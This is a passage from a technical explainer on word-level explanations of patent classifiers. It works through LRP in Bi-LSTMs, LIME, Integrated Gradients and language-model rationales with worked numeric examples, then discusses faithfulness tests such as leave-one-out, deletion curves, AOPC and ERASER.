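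It is reasonable for a word's relevance to shrink in this way, since the word's trace in the memory has shrunk by exactly the same factor. A pale first line in a long claim may therefore mean that little of it remained in the memory by the end.

### Two readings of the same text

A Bi-LSTM reads the text once in each direction, joins the final outputs of the two readings, and computes the class scores from them. LRP divides the class score between the two outputs, passes each share back through the reading that produced it, and adds the two results for each word. A word can have a positive score from one reading and a negative score from the other.

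The second reading processes the first words of the text last, which makes up for much of the forgetting at the start but not in the middle. If every forget gate were 0.99 and the text had 300 words, the first word would keep 5% of its share in one reading and all of it in the other. A word in the middle would keep about 22% in each, so it would count less than half as much as it would at either end.

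Arras and colleagues measured where relevance fell within the sentences their sentiment classifier read. They took the 1,104 test sentences with at least 19 words, cut each into ten equal stretches and added up the relevance in each stretch, ignoring signs. For four of the five classes, most of the relevance fell in the second half of the sentence. They suggest this is because film reviewers tend to introduce the subject first and give their verdict at the end. For the neutral class, most of it was near the two ends of the sentence, where the network's forward and backward readings finish. Patent claims usually name their subject at the start ("An apparatus for producing a frozen confection, comprising..."), so a patent classifier may well show a different pattern.

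Shajalal and colleagues' patent network has two stacked Bi-LSTM layers. For each position in the text, the lower layer passes the upper layer a list of numbers. Each list already mixes many words, because its left-to-right half depends on everything before that position and its right-to-left half on everything after it. LRP therefore has to pass relevance back through the lower layer from every position, and a word's score is the sum of the relevance that reaches it. A high score for "polymer" could come largely from the lower layer's output fifty words later.

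Shajalal and colleagues give no formula for gates. They say they followed an earlier published method for the Bi-LSTM, and they probably used signal-take-all, since their formula for weighted sums is the one from the sentiment study. The reference code for that study, *LRP for LSTM*, includes a Bi-LSTM with a single hidden layer, so a second layer would have required extending the code.

### Words that act through a gate

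Suppose a network scores the claim "a frozen confection free of milk" for the class of dairy products, using a memory cell that collects evidence for dairy. Each unit in the cell adds one point to the score. "Confection" adds 1. "Milk" has a candidate value of 3, which is multiplied by the input gate. After most words the gate would be 1, and the score would be 4. But the network has learned to nearly close the gate after "free of", so the gate is 0.1, "milk" adds only 0.3, and the score is 1.3.

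Deleting "free of" would raise the dairy score by 2.7, more than any other change to the claim. Under signal-take-all, however, "confection" gets 1, "milk" gets 0.3 and "free of" gets 0. These add up to 1.3, as they should, so the total does not show that anything is missing. A reader would see "free of" in white and "milk" in a pale shade, and would probably conclude that the limitation had little effect on the score.

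In the right-to-left reading, "milk" comes first and enters the memory in full, and "free" can then erase it by closing the forget gate. The forget gate gets no relevance either, so "free" is still not credited for the erasure.

In real networks, negations often do get credit. For the gate to respond to "free of" at the next word, the network has to store the fact that it has just processed the phrase. If the cell that stores this also feeds the class score or a later candidate, some relevance can reach the phrase through that cell. Arras and colleagues averaged the scores from signal-take-all over 213 two-word phrases, such as "not good", that their classifier had labelled negative. The negation had an average relevance of 2.5 for the negative class, and the positive word had −1.4. For 1,745 phrases like "not very good", the averages for the three words were, in order, 2.74, −0.34 and −2.00.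 In their sentiment study, negations supported the class "very negative" before "good" but counted against it before "waste".

So if a negation is coloured, the network used it as a signal, but if it is white, the network may have ignored it or used it only through a gate. Arras and colleagues discuss the sentence "it never fails to engage us", which their classifier got wrong, and conclude from the colours that the classifier had not taken "never" into account. That seems right, because the misclassification also suggests that it ignored the word. If the classifier had got the sentence right and "never" had still been white, the word might have affected the prediction through a gate.

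*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* describes a case in which the signal-take-all rule, which passes no relevance through gates, missed an event that mattered. In a simple game, a player moves left and right, picking up coins that count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The researchers trained a simplified LSTM to predict the final reward from a record of the moves. It learned to store the moneybag event and use it to open the input gate of a cell that counted coins. Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. When the researchers let relevance flow through the gate, the moneybag and the moves leading up to it also received some.

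### Other ways to split a product

The obvious alternative is to give the gate a share. One rule, from work on machine translation, divides the relevance in proportion to the two values. Another, from work on reinforcement learning, gives each factor half. A third variant divides in proportion to the values without their signs. The table applies all of them to two products:

| Rule | Gate 1, candidate 3, relevance 6 | Gate 0.5, candidate −0.4, relevance 1 |
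|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | gate 0, candidate 6 | gate 0, candidate 1 |
| Proportional split | gate 1.5, candidate 4.5 | gate 5, candidate −4 |
| Proportional split without signs | gate 1.5, candidate 4.5 | gate 0.56, candidate 0.44 |
| Equal split | gate 3, candidate 3 | gate 0.5, candidate 0.5 |

In the last column, the proportional split gives the gate five times the available relevance and gives the candidate relevance of the opposite sign. This happens because a gate is always positive but a candidate can be negative, so the two can nearly cancel in the denominator. To keep this rule numerically stable in their sentiment experiment, the researchers had to raise its stabilising constant to 0.2, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

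The equal split avoids this, but it still gives "free of" the wrong score. The product for "milk" has a relevance of 0.3, so the gate would get 0.15. Suppose "free of" contributed −3.2 to the gate's weighted sum and everything else contributed 1.0. The total is −2.2, and its sigmoid is 0.1. The epsilon rule divides the 0.15 in proportion to these contributions, and since −3.2 and −2.2 are both negative, "free of" gets about +0.22. It would appear to be evidence for dairy products, when its effect is the opposite. The split worked for the moneybag because that word opened a gate. A word that closes a gate also gets a positive share, and the limiting phrases in a patent claim are likely to close gates.

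Arras and colleagues justify signal-take-all mainly on the grounds that the LSTM's designers meant gates to control information, not to carry it. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* adds a derivation from deep Taylor decomposition. It treats the relevance of a product as proportional to $\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$, where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the weighted sums behind the gate and the signal. It then attributes the relevance to whatever differs between the actual values and the nearest point where this expression is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so that point has $z_s = 0$ and the same gate value. Only the signal differs, so it gets all the relevance.

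The match is only approximate when $z_s$ is far from zero, where the tanh is no longer close to linear. At $z_s = 2$, the first-order term is 2 but the tanh is 0.96. The derivation is exact if a ReLU replaces the tanh.

The choice of zero as the point of comparison matters more for the claim about milk. Comparing with zero makes sense if we want to know why the product is 0.3 and not 0, because without "milk" the gate would have nothing to let through. But an applicant who added "free of" to stay out of the dairy class wants to know why the product is 0.3 and not 3, and the gate is the reason.

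The other reason is that signal-take-all did much better in tests on a sentiment classifier, where removing words according to the equal and proportional splits had about the same effect as removing them at random. Still, the researchers found that signal-take-all's results on small arithmetic tasks got worse as they added memory cells. They suspect that larger LSTMs also use their gates to store values, in which case the argument for giving gates no relevance would not apply.

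Some researchers suggest changing the network to make it easier to explain. In one of their designs, the forget gate is always 1, the candidate depends only on the current word, and the other gates depend only on earlier outputs. Relevance can then reach a word directly only through that word's candidate, and it does not fade with distance. The researchers think such a network could solve the same problems but might need more memory cells. A patent office would have to train a new classifier to use this design, and the new explanations would not apply to the old classifier's decisions.

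## What explanations have patent classifiers been given, and how were they checked?

At least two papers had explained a few predictions of patent classifiers, though not with LRP, before Shajalal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to the best of their knowledge, no existing method of patent classification was explainable. Later researchers have had language models justify a class in whole sentences. In all of these studies people judged the explanations by reading them, and nobody reported a direct test of whether the network had relied on the highlighted words or the written reasons.

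### Removing words at random

Grzeszczyk and Grzeszczyk (2021), in *Improving the Discovery of Technological Opportunities Using Patent Classification*, wanted managers to trust a neural network that sorts patents by technology. They fine-tuned BERT, a transformer pretrained on general English text, to sort US patents into 130 IPC classes. They trained it on 220,000 patents from 2006 to 2014 and tested it on 4,000 from 2015. They kept only patents with a single label, which removes many of the hard cases, and gave the network at most 70 words of title and abstract. The network's top-ranked class was correct for 3,224 test patents (80.6%), and the correct class was among its top five for 3,832 (95.8%).

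They explained two of these predictions with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had published in 2016. LIME needs no access to the weights or activations of the classifier. It only needs to be able to run it:

1. It makes many altered copies of the text, each with some words removed at random.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the class.
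3. It fits a simple linear model that predicts this probability from the words present in each copy. Copies that are closer to the original usually count for more.
4. It reports the weights of the linear model as the explanation. A positive weight means that the probability tended to be higher when the word was present.

The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes the linear model as a surrogate that mimics the classifier on slightly changed versions of one text.

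Suppose a text consists of the words "rifle", "sight" and "light", and we want to explain the probability of the class Weapons. With three words there are only eight possible copies, so we can try them all. (The numbers are invented.)

| Words kept | Probability of Weapons |
|---|---|
| rifle, sight, light | 0.6 |
| rifle, sight | 0.9 |
| rifle, light | 0.5 |
| rifle | 0.8 |
| sight, light | 0.1 |
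| sight | 0.2 |
| light | 0.0 |
| none | 0.1 |

If all copies count equally, a word's weight is the average probability with the word minus the average without it. "Rifle" gets 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, "sight" gets 0.1, and "light" gets −0.2. But removing "light" from the full text raises the probability by 0.3. The weight is smaller in size because LIME also averages over copies without "rifle", where "light" matters less. The linear model also predicts 0.65 for the full text, while the classifier gives 0.6.

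Removing words from a 70-word text can produce about 10²¹ different copies, so LIME can only try a sample, and a different sample gives somewhat different weights. Grzeszczyk and Grzeszczyk don't report how many copies they used or how closely the linear model matched BERT on them, so we can't tell how much of each explanation comes from the approximation.

One of their two examples is a patent that BERT correctly assigned to F41, the class for weapons, although its abstract has many words related to optics. According to LIME, "light" and "brightness" lowered the probability of F41, and BERT's second choice was G02, the class for optics. The authors conclude that the network was not completely sure, which seems right. The other example is a patent about bridges, which BERT easily assigned to E01, the class for the construction of roads, railways and bridges. The authors attribute this to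 the bridge-building vocabulary in its title and abstract.

The weapons example also shows how LIME and LRP can differ without either being wrong. LIME explains the probability, which also depends on the scores of the other classes. If "light" only raises the Optics score, LIME treats it as evidence against Weapons, while LRP starting from the Weapons score might well assign it no relevance.

The authors checked the explanations only by reading the words and finding that they fitted the class. Both predictions were correct, and the paper doesn't explain how they picked these two out of 4,000. They warn that their reduced dataset could have introduced noise, so the explanations might focus partly on insignificant features. Still, LIME's weights come from running the network on changed texts, so they at least summarise how the network responded to those changes.

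### Three abstracts that looked right

Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues (2022), in *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict the IPC subclass of an application from its abstract. They explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients. The slope of the class score at the actual text can be misleading, so this method averages the slopes at small steps from an empty input, for example word vectors full of zeros, to the actual text. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs.

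A unit that computes max(0, x − 1) outputs 2 for an input of 3. Its slope is 0 when x is below 1 and 1 when x is above 1. The slope averages 2/3 from 0 to 3, so Integrated Gradients gives the input 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is the whole output. Gradient × input uses only the slope at x = 3, so it gives the input 3 × 1 = 3.

Suzgun and colleagues printed highlighted abstracts from three applications, by Ford (entertainment in self-driving cars), Google (training neural networks without overfitting) and Tinder (matching user profiles). The classifier was right about all three. The highest-scoring words appeared to belong to each application's main technology, and they took this as confirmation that their models had learned useful features of the subclasses.

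The same paper also describes classifiers trained to predict whether the patent office would accept an application, a much harder task. According to a footnote, the highlights for a couple of those predictions were "less insightful", and the paper does not show them. This is an ordinary editorial choice, but it means that readers of such papers mostly see highlights that somebody has already found sensible. That selection makes the highlights weaker evidence that the method works.

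According to the caption, green marks words that contribute more to the class and red marks words that contribute less. But Captum, the software used, normally shows negative scores in red, so readers may mistake words that counted against the class for words that counted slightly in its favour.

Reading explanations is still useful for catching those that are plainly broken. The same paper lists the most probable words in each subclass according to a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word counts. For A61K, medical preparations, the list includes "computer", "files" and "conductive". These probabilities come directly from the model, not from a separate explanation method, so most likely somebody matched the word lists to the wrong subclasses. A reader notices this at once, but would miss a wrong highlight that looked plausible.

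### Relevance propagation on nine broad classes

Shajalal and colleagues used the CPC's broadest level, with nine classes such as Chemistry, Physics and Electricity, rather than the 667 subclasses that came with one of their datasets. They chose the broad level so that the explanations would be easier to understand.

They represented words with FastText, which builds a word's vector from short sequences of its letters, so even a newly coined reagent name gets a vector. The vector for "methacrylamide", for instance, is built from many of the same sequences as the vector for "acrylamide". They expect vectors trained on patents to capture technical terms better than the ones they used, which came from general text.

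The paper trains three networks. The Bi-LSTM has two stacked recurrent layers and two ordinary ones. The CNN has one convolutional layer, and the CNN-BiLSTM puts a convolutional layer in front of the recurrent ones. According to the paper, the CNN-BiLSTM averages the convolutional output over all positions before passing it to the Bi-LSTM. This would give the Bi-LSTM a single vector instead of a sequence, so the description is probably incomplete.

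One dataset, from the AI-Growth-Lab, has 1.5 million patent claims, of which the authors used 80% for training. The other, a part of a collection called BigPatent, has 35,000 patents, with 25,000 for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing. The authors suggest that the networks did better on BigPatent because it includes abstracts written by people. These are the F1 scores:

| Network | AI-Growth-Lab | BigPatent |
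|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| CNN | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Some of the other numbers in the paper can't be right. For the class "General", the Bi-LSTM has a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.46 and an F1 score of 0.41. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it has to lie between them, and the correct value is about 0.56. The overall precision of 0.79 is also a problem, because it equals the precision for Human necessities, the best of the nine classes. The other eight range from 0.60 to 0.78, and the plain average of all nine is 0.72. An average could match the highest value only if the other classes had almost no weight, so the overall and class-by-class results probably come from different runs.

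With a recall of 0.46, the network missed more than half of the General patents. Shajalal and colleagues suspect that these patents use more everyday words. Another possible reason is that "General" appears to be section Y of the CPC, which offices use to tag documents that usually belong to another section as well. Such a patent may read like one from Chemistry or Electricity. LRP could have helped by marking the words that led the network to the other class, but the paper doesn't include an example of a known mistake.

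The paper also compares its F1 score of 0.78 with scores between 0.68 and 0.70 for three earlier models, and concludes that its approach is effective. The earlier scores appear to come from tasks with several hundred subclasses, where a classifier has far more ways to be wrong than with nine sections. Jiang, Sun and Goetz (2025), in *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification*, retrained each patent classifier they compared on the same data, because the published results came from different datasets and were not directly comparable.

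### Reading the three claims

Shajalal and colleagues ran LRP with a stabiliser of 0.001 and printed three highlighted claims. They don't say which network or dataset the claims come from. The texts start with the claim number and look like raw claims, which suggests they come from the AI-Growth-Lab data, where the best F1 score was 0.69.

The first example is the paper-coating claim that the network classified as Chemistry. The study lists "alkali", "alkyl", "monomer", "acid" and similar words as the most relevant and describes them all as related to organic chemistry. "Stiffness" and "enhancing" also received relevance. These are not chemical terms, but the study notes that the coating is meant to enhance the stiffness of paper.

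Another claim describes a modem that saves power by using fewer channels, and the network classified it as Electricity. The paper lists "power", "channel", "modem", "device", "bonded", "bandwidth" and "data" among the most relevant words. It explains that "device" is used in other fields too, but can also refer to any electrical instrument. The printed claim contains "define" but not "device", so this may be a misreading. Either way, the paper gives a good reason for a highlight that does not seem to exist, and any reader could do the same.

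Some highlighted words fitted neither Chemistry nor Electricity. The paper suggests that such words may be important for describing any scientific object and that their FastText vectors may carry useful information. Technical words and words about an invention's purpose are therefore taken to support the explanation, and general words are not counted against it. It is hard to think of a highlighted word that would have counted as evidence against LRP.

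The remaining claim describes a process for making paper pulp from raw paper, calcium carbonate, starch, polyvinyl alcohol, water and bleach. The caption gives its class as Chemistry, but paper-making belongs in Textiles. The patent may well have a Chemistry symbol too, since its ingredients are chemicals, but the authors give neither the correct class nor the network's score for Textiles, and they don't discuss the highlighted words. The Bi-LSTM's recall for Textiles on BigPatent was 0.74, so it put about a quarter of those patents into other classes, and this claim could be one of them. If it is, highlights on the names of chemicals would make the mistake look reasonable.

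Reading highlights this way is an especially weak check with only nine broad classes. Nearly every technical noun in a chemical claim is a plausible sign of Chemistry, so random highlights on these nouns would also look sensible. Poor highlights would be easier to spot for a narrow subgroup. For the ice cream subgroup A23G 9/086, the highlights would have to include the words about the rotating container and the coolant, not just "frozen".

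Shajalal and colleagues acknowledge that patent industry experts still need to evaluate the explanations, and they plan a user study. *Limitations of Feature Attribution in Long Text Classification of Standards* makes a more systematic comparison with human judgment in a neighbouring field. It analyses about 1,000 long technical documents with human-annotated evidence and measures the plausibility and running time of two explanation methods. Such annotations prevent a reader from inventing a justification after seeing the highlights, because people mark the evidence independently of the method. But they record what a person would rely on, so an accurate explanation of a network that uses different words would get a low score.

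### Reasons from a second model

Researchers have also used language models to explain patent classes in sentences, often called rationales. *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* (Yoo, Zhang and Cao, 2025) uses rationales to improve the training of a classifier. A large model, the teacher, reads each training patent and writes down its CPC subclasses with a rationale of fewer than 60 words. A much smaller model, the student, learns to predict the subclasses. The student neither reads nor writes the rationales, which only determine how much each patent counts in its training.

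The weight of a patent depends on three trust signals:

- **Self-consistency:** The teacher writes three rationales for the same patent. A program turns each of them into a vector and computes how similar the vectors are on average.
- **Class entailment alignment:** The program measures the similarity between the rationale and a one-sentence definition of the class, which a language model also writes.
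- **LLM agreement scoring:** Another large model reads the patent, the labels and the rationale, and rates from 1 to 5 how well the rationale supports the labels.

The trust score is the average of the three signals. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is 0.8, and the student's error on this patent counts for 80% of its normal weight. The researchers also drop every patent that scores below a threshold, usually 0.9. The third signal may affect the score less than it seems to. The paper converts the rating to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function. If the researchers applied it directly to the ratings, the worst rating of 1 became 0.73 and the best became 0.99, so even a completely made-up rationale lowered the trust score by less than 0.09.

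Yoo and colleagues tested the method on a collection of two million US patents with 637 subclasses, and report a gain of up to 38.7% in macro-F1. This measure averages the F1 scores of all classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The following results show where the gain comes from:

| Student | Size (parameters) | Training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | labels only | 0.401 |
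| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | trust score, threshold 0.8 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | trust score, threshold 0.9 | 0.404 |
| Falcon3-3B | 3 billion | trust score, threshold 0.9 | 0.556 |

The 38.7% gain is the difference between the first row and the last, whose student is five times the size. For the same student, the gain is less than 1% at the usual threshold and 15% at a threshold of 0.8. The paper attributes the rest to the larger model's greater capacity, but it doesn't report results for a Falcon3-3B trained on labels alone, so it is unclear how much the trust scores contributed. The method did better on micro-F1, which pools all decisions and so mostly reflects the common classes. The small student's micro-F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.960.

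To check the trust scores, three people with experience in patent examination rated 1,000 rationales from 1 to 5 on logical consistency, alignment with the definition of the predicted class, and technical plausibility. The correlation between the trust scores and the ratings was 0.685, so the trust scores account for a little under half of the variation in the ratings.

The correlations for parts of the trust score are inconsistent, though. Self-consistency alone correlates with the ratings at 0.623 and class alignment alone at 0.612, but the two together correlate at only 0.584. An average of two scores that both correlate positively with the ratings must correlate with them at least as well as the weaker score does. The same problem appears with self-consistency and the second model's rating, which correlate at 0.623 and 0.528 separately but 0.475 together. Either the values come from different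 samples or some of them are wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the 0.685 as well.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show what the classifier relied on. Suppose the student has learned to associate a law firm's stock phrase with H04L, the subclass for digital communication, and assigns a new patent to H04L because of that phrase. The teacher reads the same patent and writes that it covers data transmission protocols and error correction. Expert raters would rightly give this rationale full marks because it is consistent, fits the class and is technically sound. But it doesn't mention the phrase, and the student had no part in writing it.

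The rationales may not explain the teacher's choices either. The prompt asks the teacher for its labels before its reasoning, so the teacher justifies a class it has already named. The trust score would also penalise a rationale that accurately reported a bad reason. If a teacher wrote "I chose H04L because of the stock phrase in the first line", its rationale would have little in common with the definition of H04L, and the patent would get less weight in training or be dropped. A rationale that paraphrased the definition would score well whatever the teacher had based its choice on.

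Yoo and colleagues suggest attaching the trust score to each classification so that reviewers can look at the doubtful ones first. This could work as a rough filter, although the teacher and the rating model would also have to process every new patent. The paper doesn't report testing whether changing a patent's text or a rationale would change the class.

### Reasons from the classifier itself

Jiang and colleagues use models with seven or eight billion parameters that justify their own classifications. The models read a patent's claims and choose among 500 IPC subclasses in three steps, writing a short justification and then a code at each step. For a clock signal generator, one model first wrote that the invention concerns electronic circuits and chose section H (electricity). It then wrote that the circuits generate and manipulate clock signals and chose class H03. Finally, it cited a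 "delay-locked loop" that controls the phase of the signals and chose subclass H03L.

The models learned to write these justifications from GPT-5. The researchers gave GPT-5 the claims and the correct subclass and told it to reconstruct the reasoning that leads there, without proposing alternatives. They read the results, kept 6,000 examples with correct and well-grounded justifications, and trained the models on them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the models received a reward for correct codes and a smaller one for answers of the right length. The better model chose the right subclass for 59.9% of the US test patents, compared with 56.5% for the same model trained only on labels.

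The researchers checked by hand whether each justification was correct and whether the evidence it cited was in the claims. At each of the three steps, 94% to 95% passed. Most of the failures were minor. For instance, one model described A01K, which covers animal husbandry, as a "toys domain". Checking the cited evidence against the claims is an improvement on the earlier studies, since it would have caught a highlighted "device" that isn't in the claim.

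But the researchers only checked justifications for patents that the model had classified correctly. Even the better model got about 1,000 of the 2,500 US test patents wrong, and the paper discusses only two of these errors. In one, the patent claims a piece of DNA and the plants and seeds that contain it. Its main subclass is A01H, for new plants, but the model chose C12N, which includes genetic engineering. The researchers write that the model focused on the DNA and ignored the plants and seeds. Yet the model's justification mentions both, as "stably transformed plants, including seeds". The justification therefore doesn't show why the model went wrong, and the researchers' explanation is a guess about what happened inside the model.

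Two of their training experiments come closer to testing whether the justifications matter. When they removed the reward for length, the models stopped writing justifications and gave only the codes. Accuracy went from 59.9% to 59.7% for the better model and from 59.0% to 59.4% for the other. When they trained one model on unchecked GPT-5 justifications, its own justifications had more factual errors, but its accuracy hardly changed (58.7% instead of 59.0%).

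Models can evidently classify patents just as well with poor justifications, or with none. This makes it doubtful that the justifications affect the predictions much, but a model trained to write them is a different network from one trained without them, and it might use them even if the other can manage without. To find out, we could take the model that writes justifications, replace its justification for the clock signal generator with one about antennas, and see whether it still chooses H03L. The justification comes before the code, so it could influence the choice. In Yoo and colleagues' design, by contrast, changing the rationale for a new patent could never change the student's prediction.

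## What would make a word-level explanation faithful, and how can that be tested?

The patent studies left readers to judge whether the highlighted words made sense. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that such judgments tend to mix up. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction.

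### One quality without the other

Suppose a network has learned that claims with the phrase "in an amount sufficient to" are usually chemical. It gives such a claim a Chemistry score of 5, and the highlights fall on "acid" and "monomer". A chemist would approve of them. But deleting both words lowers the score only to 4.8, while deleting the phrase lowers it to 0.5. The highlights are plausible and unfaithful. (This example and the next are invented.)

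Another network has learned to associate "about" with Chemistry because chemical claims are full of ranges, such as "from about 5 to about 10 percent". If its explanations highlight "about" and deleting the word makes the Chemistry score fall sharply, the highlights are faithful, even though a reader would probably conclude that the explanation method is broken. The developer can also learn from them that the network may classify a claim for a beam "about 5 metres long" as Chemistry.

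Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model reasons would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with words that people marked as correct evidence, since a method must be able to explain wrong predictions too. Even an explanation that helps its users can be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted commas and make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect the model's reasons.

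Work on images suggests that making explanations more plausible does not reliably make them more faithful. In experiments with planted shortcuts, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that some training methods improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness, and that one of them made the network more robust to shortcuts but its explanations less faithful. Similarly, Akter et al. (2026) argue in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that when highlights on medical images overlap better with a tumour, this does not establish that the classifier relies more on the tumour.

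To test faithfulness without human judges we need a definition that involves only the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes one with three ingredients: a model, a set of changes to the text, and a tolerance. The scores have to predict the effect of each change to within the tolerance, and the changed texts must not be too unlike the training data. An explanation can therefore be faithful with respect to one kind of change and unfaithful with respect to another. (Checking that the scores add up to the model's output would be easier, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to add up pass that check trivially.)

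### Leaving out one word

The simplest change is to remove a single word and run the network again. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, define the leave-one-out score of word $i$ as

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class score of the full text and $f(x_{\setminus i})$ is the score without word $i$. A positive result means that the word supported the class. The calculation uses only the network's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same leave-one-out scores. In a purely linear network, LRP gives the same scores as leave-one-out.

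The three-word network from earlier has ReLU units, so the two can differ. Setting one word at a time to zero gives:

| Word removed | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Chemistry score | Leave-one-out score | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1 | 5 | | |
| polymer | 1 | 3 | −1 | 6 | 6 |
| paper | 3 | 0 | 6 | −1 | −2 |
| water | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The two methods agree on "polymer" and "water" but not on "paper". If we gradually reduce the value of "paper" from 1, the Chemistry score first rises at a rate of two points per 1.0 reduction, as LRP's −2 implies. At 0.5 the unit $h_2$ reaches zero and switches off, and reducing "paper" further has no effect. Removing the word therefore raises the score by one point instead of two. LRP describes the network with both units active, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing the word.

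In this example, LRP's scores faithfully predict the effect of removing single words with a tolerance of 1, but not with a tolerance of 0.5. You et al. measure agreement by the correlation between the scores and the effects, which is 0.995 here.

Removing one word at a time is slow, because a claim of 300 words needs 301 runs of the network, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. The larger problem is that this method can miss words that matter a great deal.

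### Why "channel" can seem to have no effect

Suppose a patent claim for a modem contains "channel" ten times, and a convolutional network has a filter that responds to the word with an activation of 4, which adds 4 points to the Electricity score. Max pooling keeps only the filter's largest activation, so deleting one "channel" doesn't change the score, because the other nine still produce a 4. Each occurrence therefore gets a leave-one-out score of zero, although deleting all ten would lower the Electricity score by 4 points.

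A Bi-LSTM can behave in almost the same way. Suppose each of a word's five occurrences adds 1 to a memory cell that forgets nothing. The memory ends at 5, and its tanh is 0.9999. Deleting one occurrence lowers the memory to 4 but the tanh only to 0.9993, while deleting all five lowers both to zero. With average pooling, deleting one occurrence does have an effect.

The difficulty arises because these tests assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show how it can fail with a model that outputs 1 if at least one of two words is present. If both are present, removing either one changes nothing, so each should get a score of 0. But removing both changes the output by 1, so the two scores should also add up to 1, which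 is impossible. A disagreement between LRP and leave-one-out about a repeated word is therefore not in itself evidence against LRP.

One remedy is to remove every occurrence of a word at once and compare the effect with the sum of the occurrences' relevances. This works for exact repetitions, but not if either "bandwidth" or "modem" alone would have been enough for the network to choose Electricity, because then neither word is necessary.

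### Deleting words in order

A deletion test removes more and more words, so it can reveal the effect of words that act together:

1. Rank the words by relevance.
2. Remove the most relevant word, run the network, and record the class score.
3. Remove the next one as well, and continue until no words are left.
4. Repeat the procedure from the full text, starting with the least relevant word.

If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly when the most relevant words go first and stay high when they go last. In the three-word network the LRP order is "polymer", "water", "paper":

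| Words removed | Chemistry score, most relevant first | Chemistry score, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | −1 | 6 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average after removals | −1 | 3.33 |

The difference between the two averages, 4.33, measures the area between the curves, and You et al. use it as one of their measures. Three words can be removed in six orders, which give 1.33 on average. The LRP order gives the lowest average of the six and its reverse gives the highest, so LRP gets the best possible result on this measure.

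LRP gets this result even though its score for "paper" is twice as large as the effect of removing the word, because a deletion test depends only on how the scores rank the words. If LRP had given "paper" +0.5 instead of −2, the sign would have been wrong, but the ranking and the result would have been the same. A deletion test can therefore support a claim about which words matter most, but not about how much each one matters or, in general, in which direction.

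Repeated words also complicate the deletion test. If "channel" appears ten times, LRP in the max-pooling network may give all the relevance to one occurrence and none to the other nine. Deleting that one first does not change the score, and the test may not delete the others until much later, so the curve stays flat. We can avoid this by running LRP again after each deletion, so that it marks the remaining occurrences one by one until none are left and the score falls.

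A common summary of the curve is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Edin and colleagues write as

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1..i})\right]$$

where $x_{\setminus 1..i}$ is the text without the first $i$ words in the ranking. This is the average drop in the output. In the example it is 6 when the most relevant word goes first and 1.67 when it goes last.

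### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer, use two related measures. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability of the predicted class $j$ and let $r$ be the set of highlighted words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

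Comprehensiveness is the drop in the class probability when we remove the highlighted words, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when we keep only the highlighted words, and it should be low. If we highlight only "polymer" in the three-word network and use the class score instead of the probability, comprehensiveness is 5 − (−1) = 6 and sufficiency is 5 − 4 = 1, so "polymer" alone explains the score quite well.

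Both measures use the probability, which may stay close to one even when the class score halves, so words that strongly influence the score can seem to have little effect.

LRP and similar methods give every word a number instead of selecting a few, so DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results. They repeat this with random scores for comparison. The table shows their results for a classifier of film reviews and one that judges whether a medical article reports an effect. "Agreement" measures how well the scores pick out the words that people marked, and 1 is perfect.

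| Source of the scores | Reviews: agreement | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Articles: agreement | Articles: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.506 | −0.002 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.014 | −0.001 |

The attention weights, which here determine how much each word counts in the vector for the whole text, agreed best with people in both cases. But for the reviews, removing the words that LIME ranked highest affected the prediction more than removing those with the most attention, and for the articles, removing the words with the most attention had no more effect than removing random ones. The invented chemist's case thus also occurs in real data, although the classifier of medical articles was poor (an F1 score of 0.43), and DeYoung and colleagues note that the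 measures barely differ between methods when the model performs badly.

### Why scores from different networks are hard to compare

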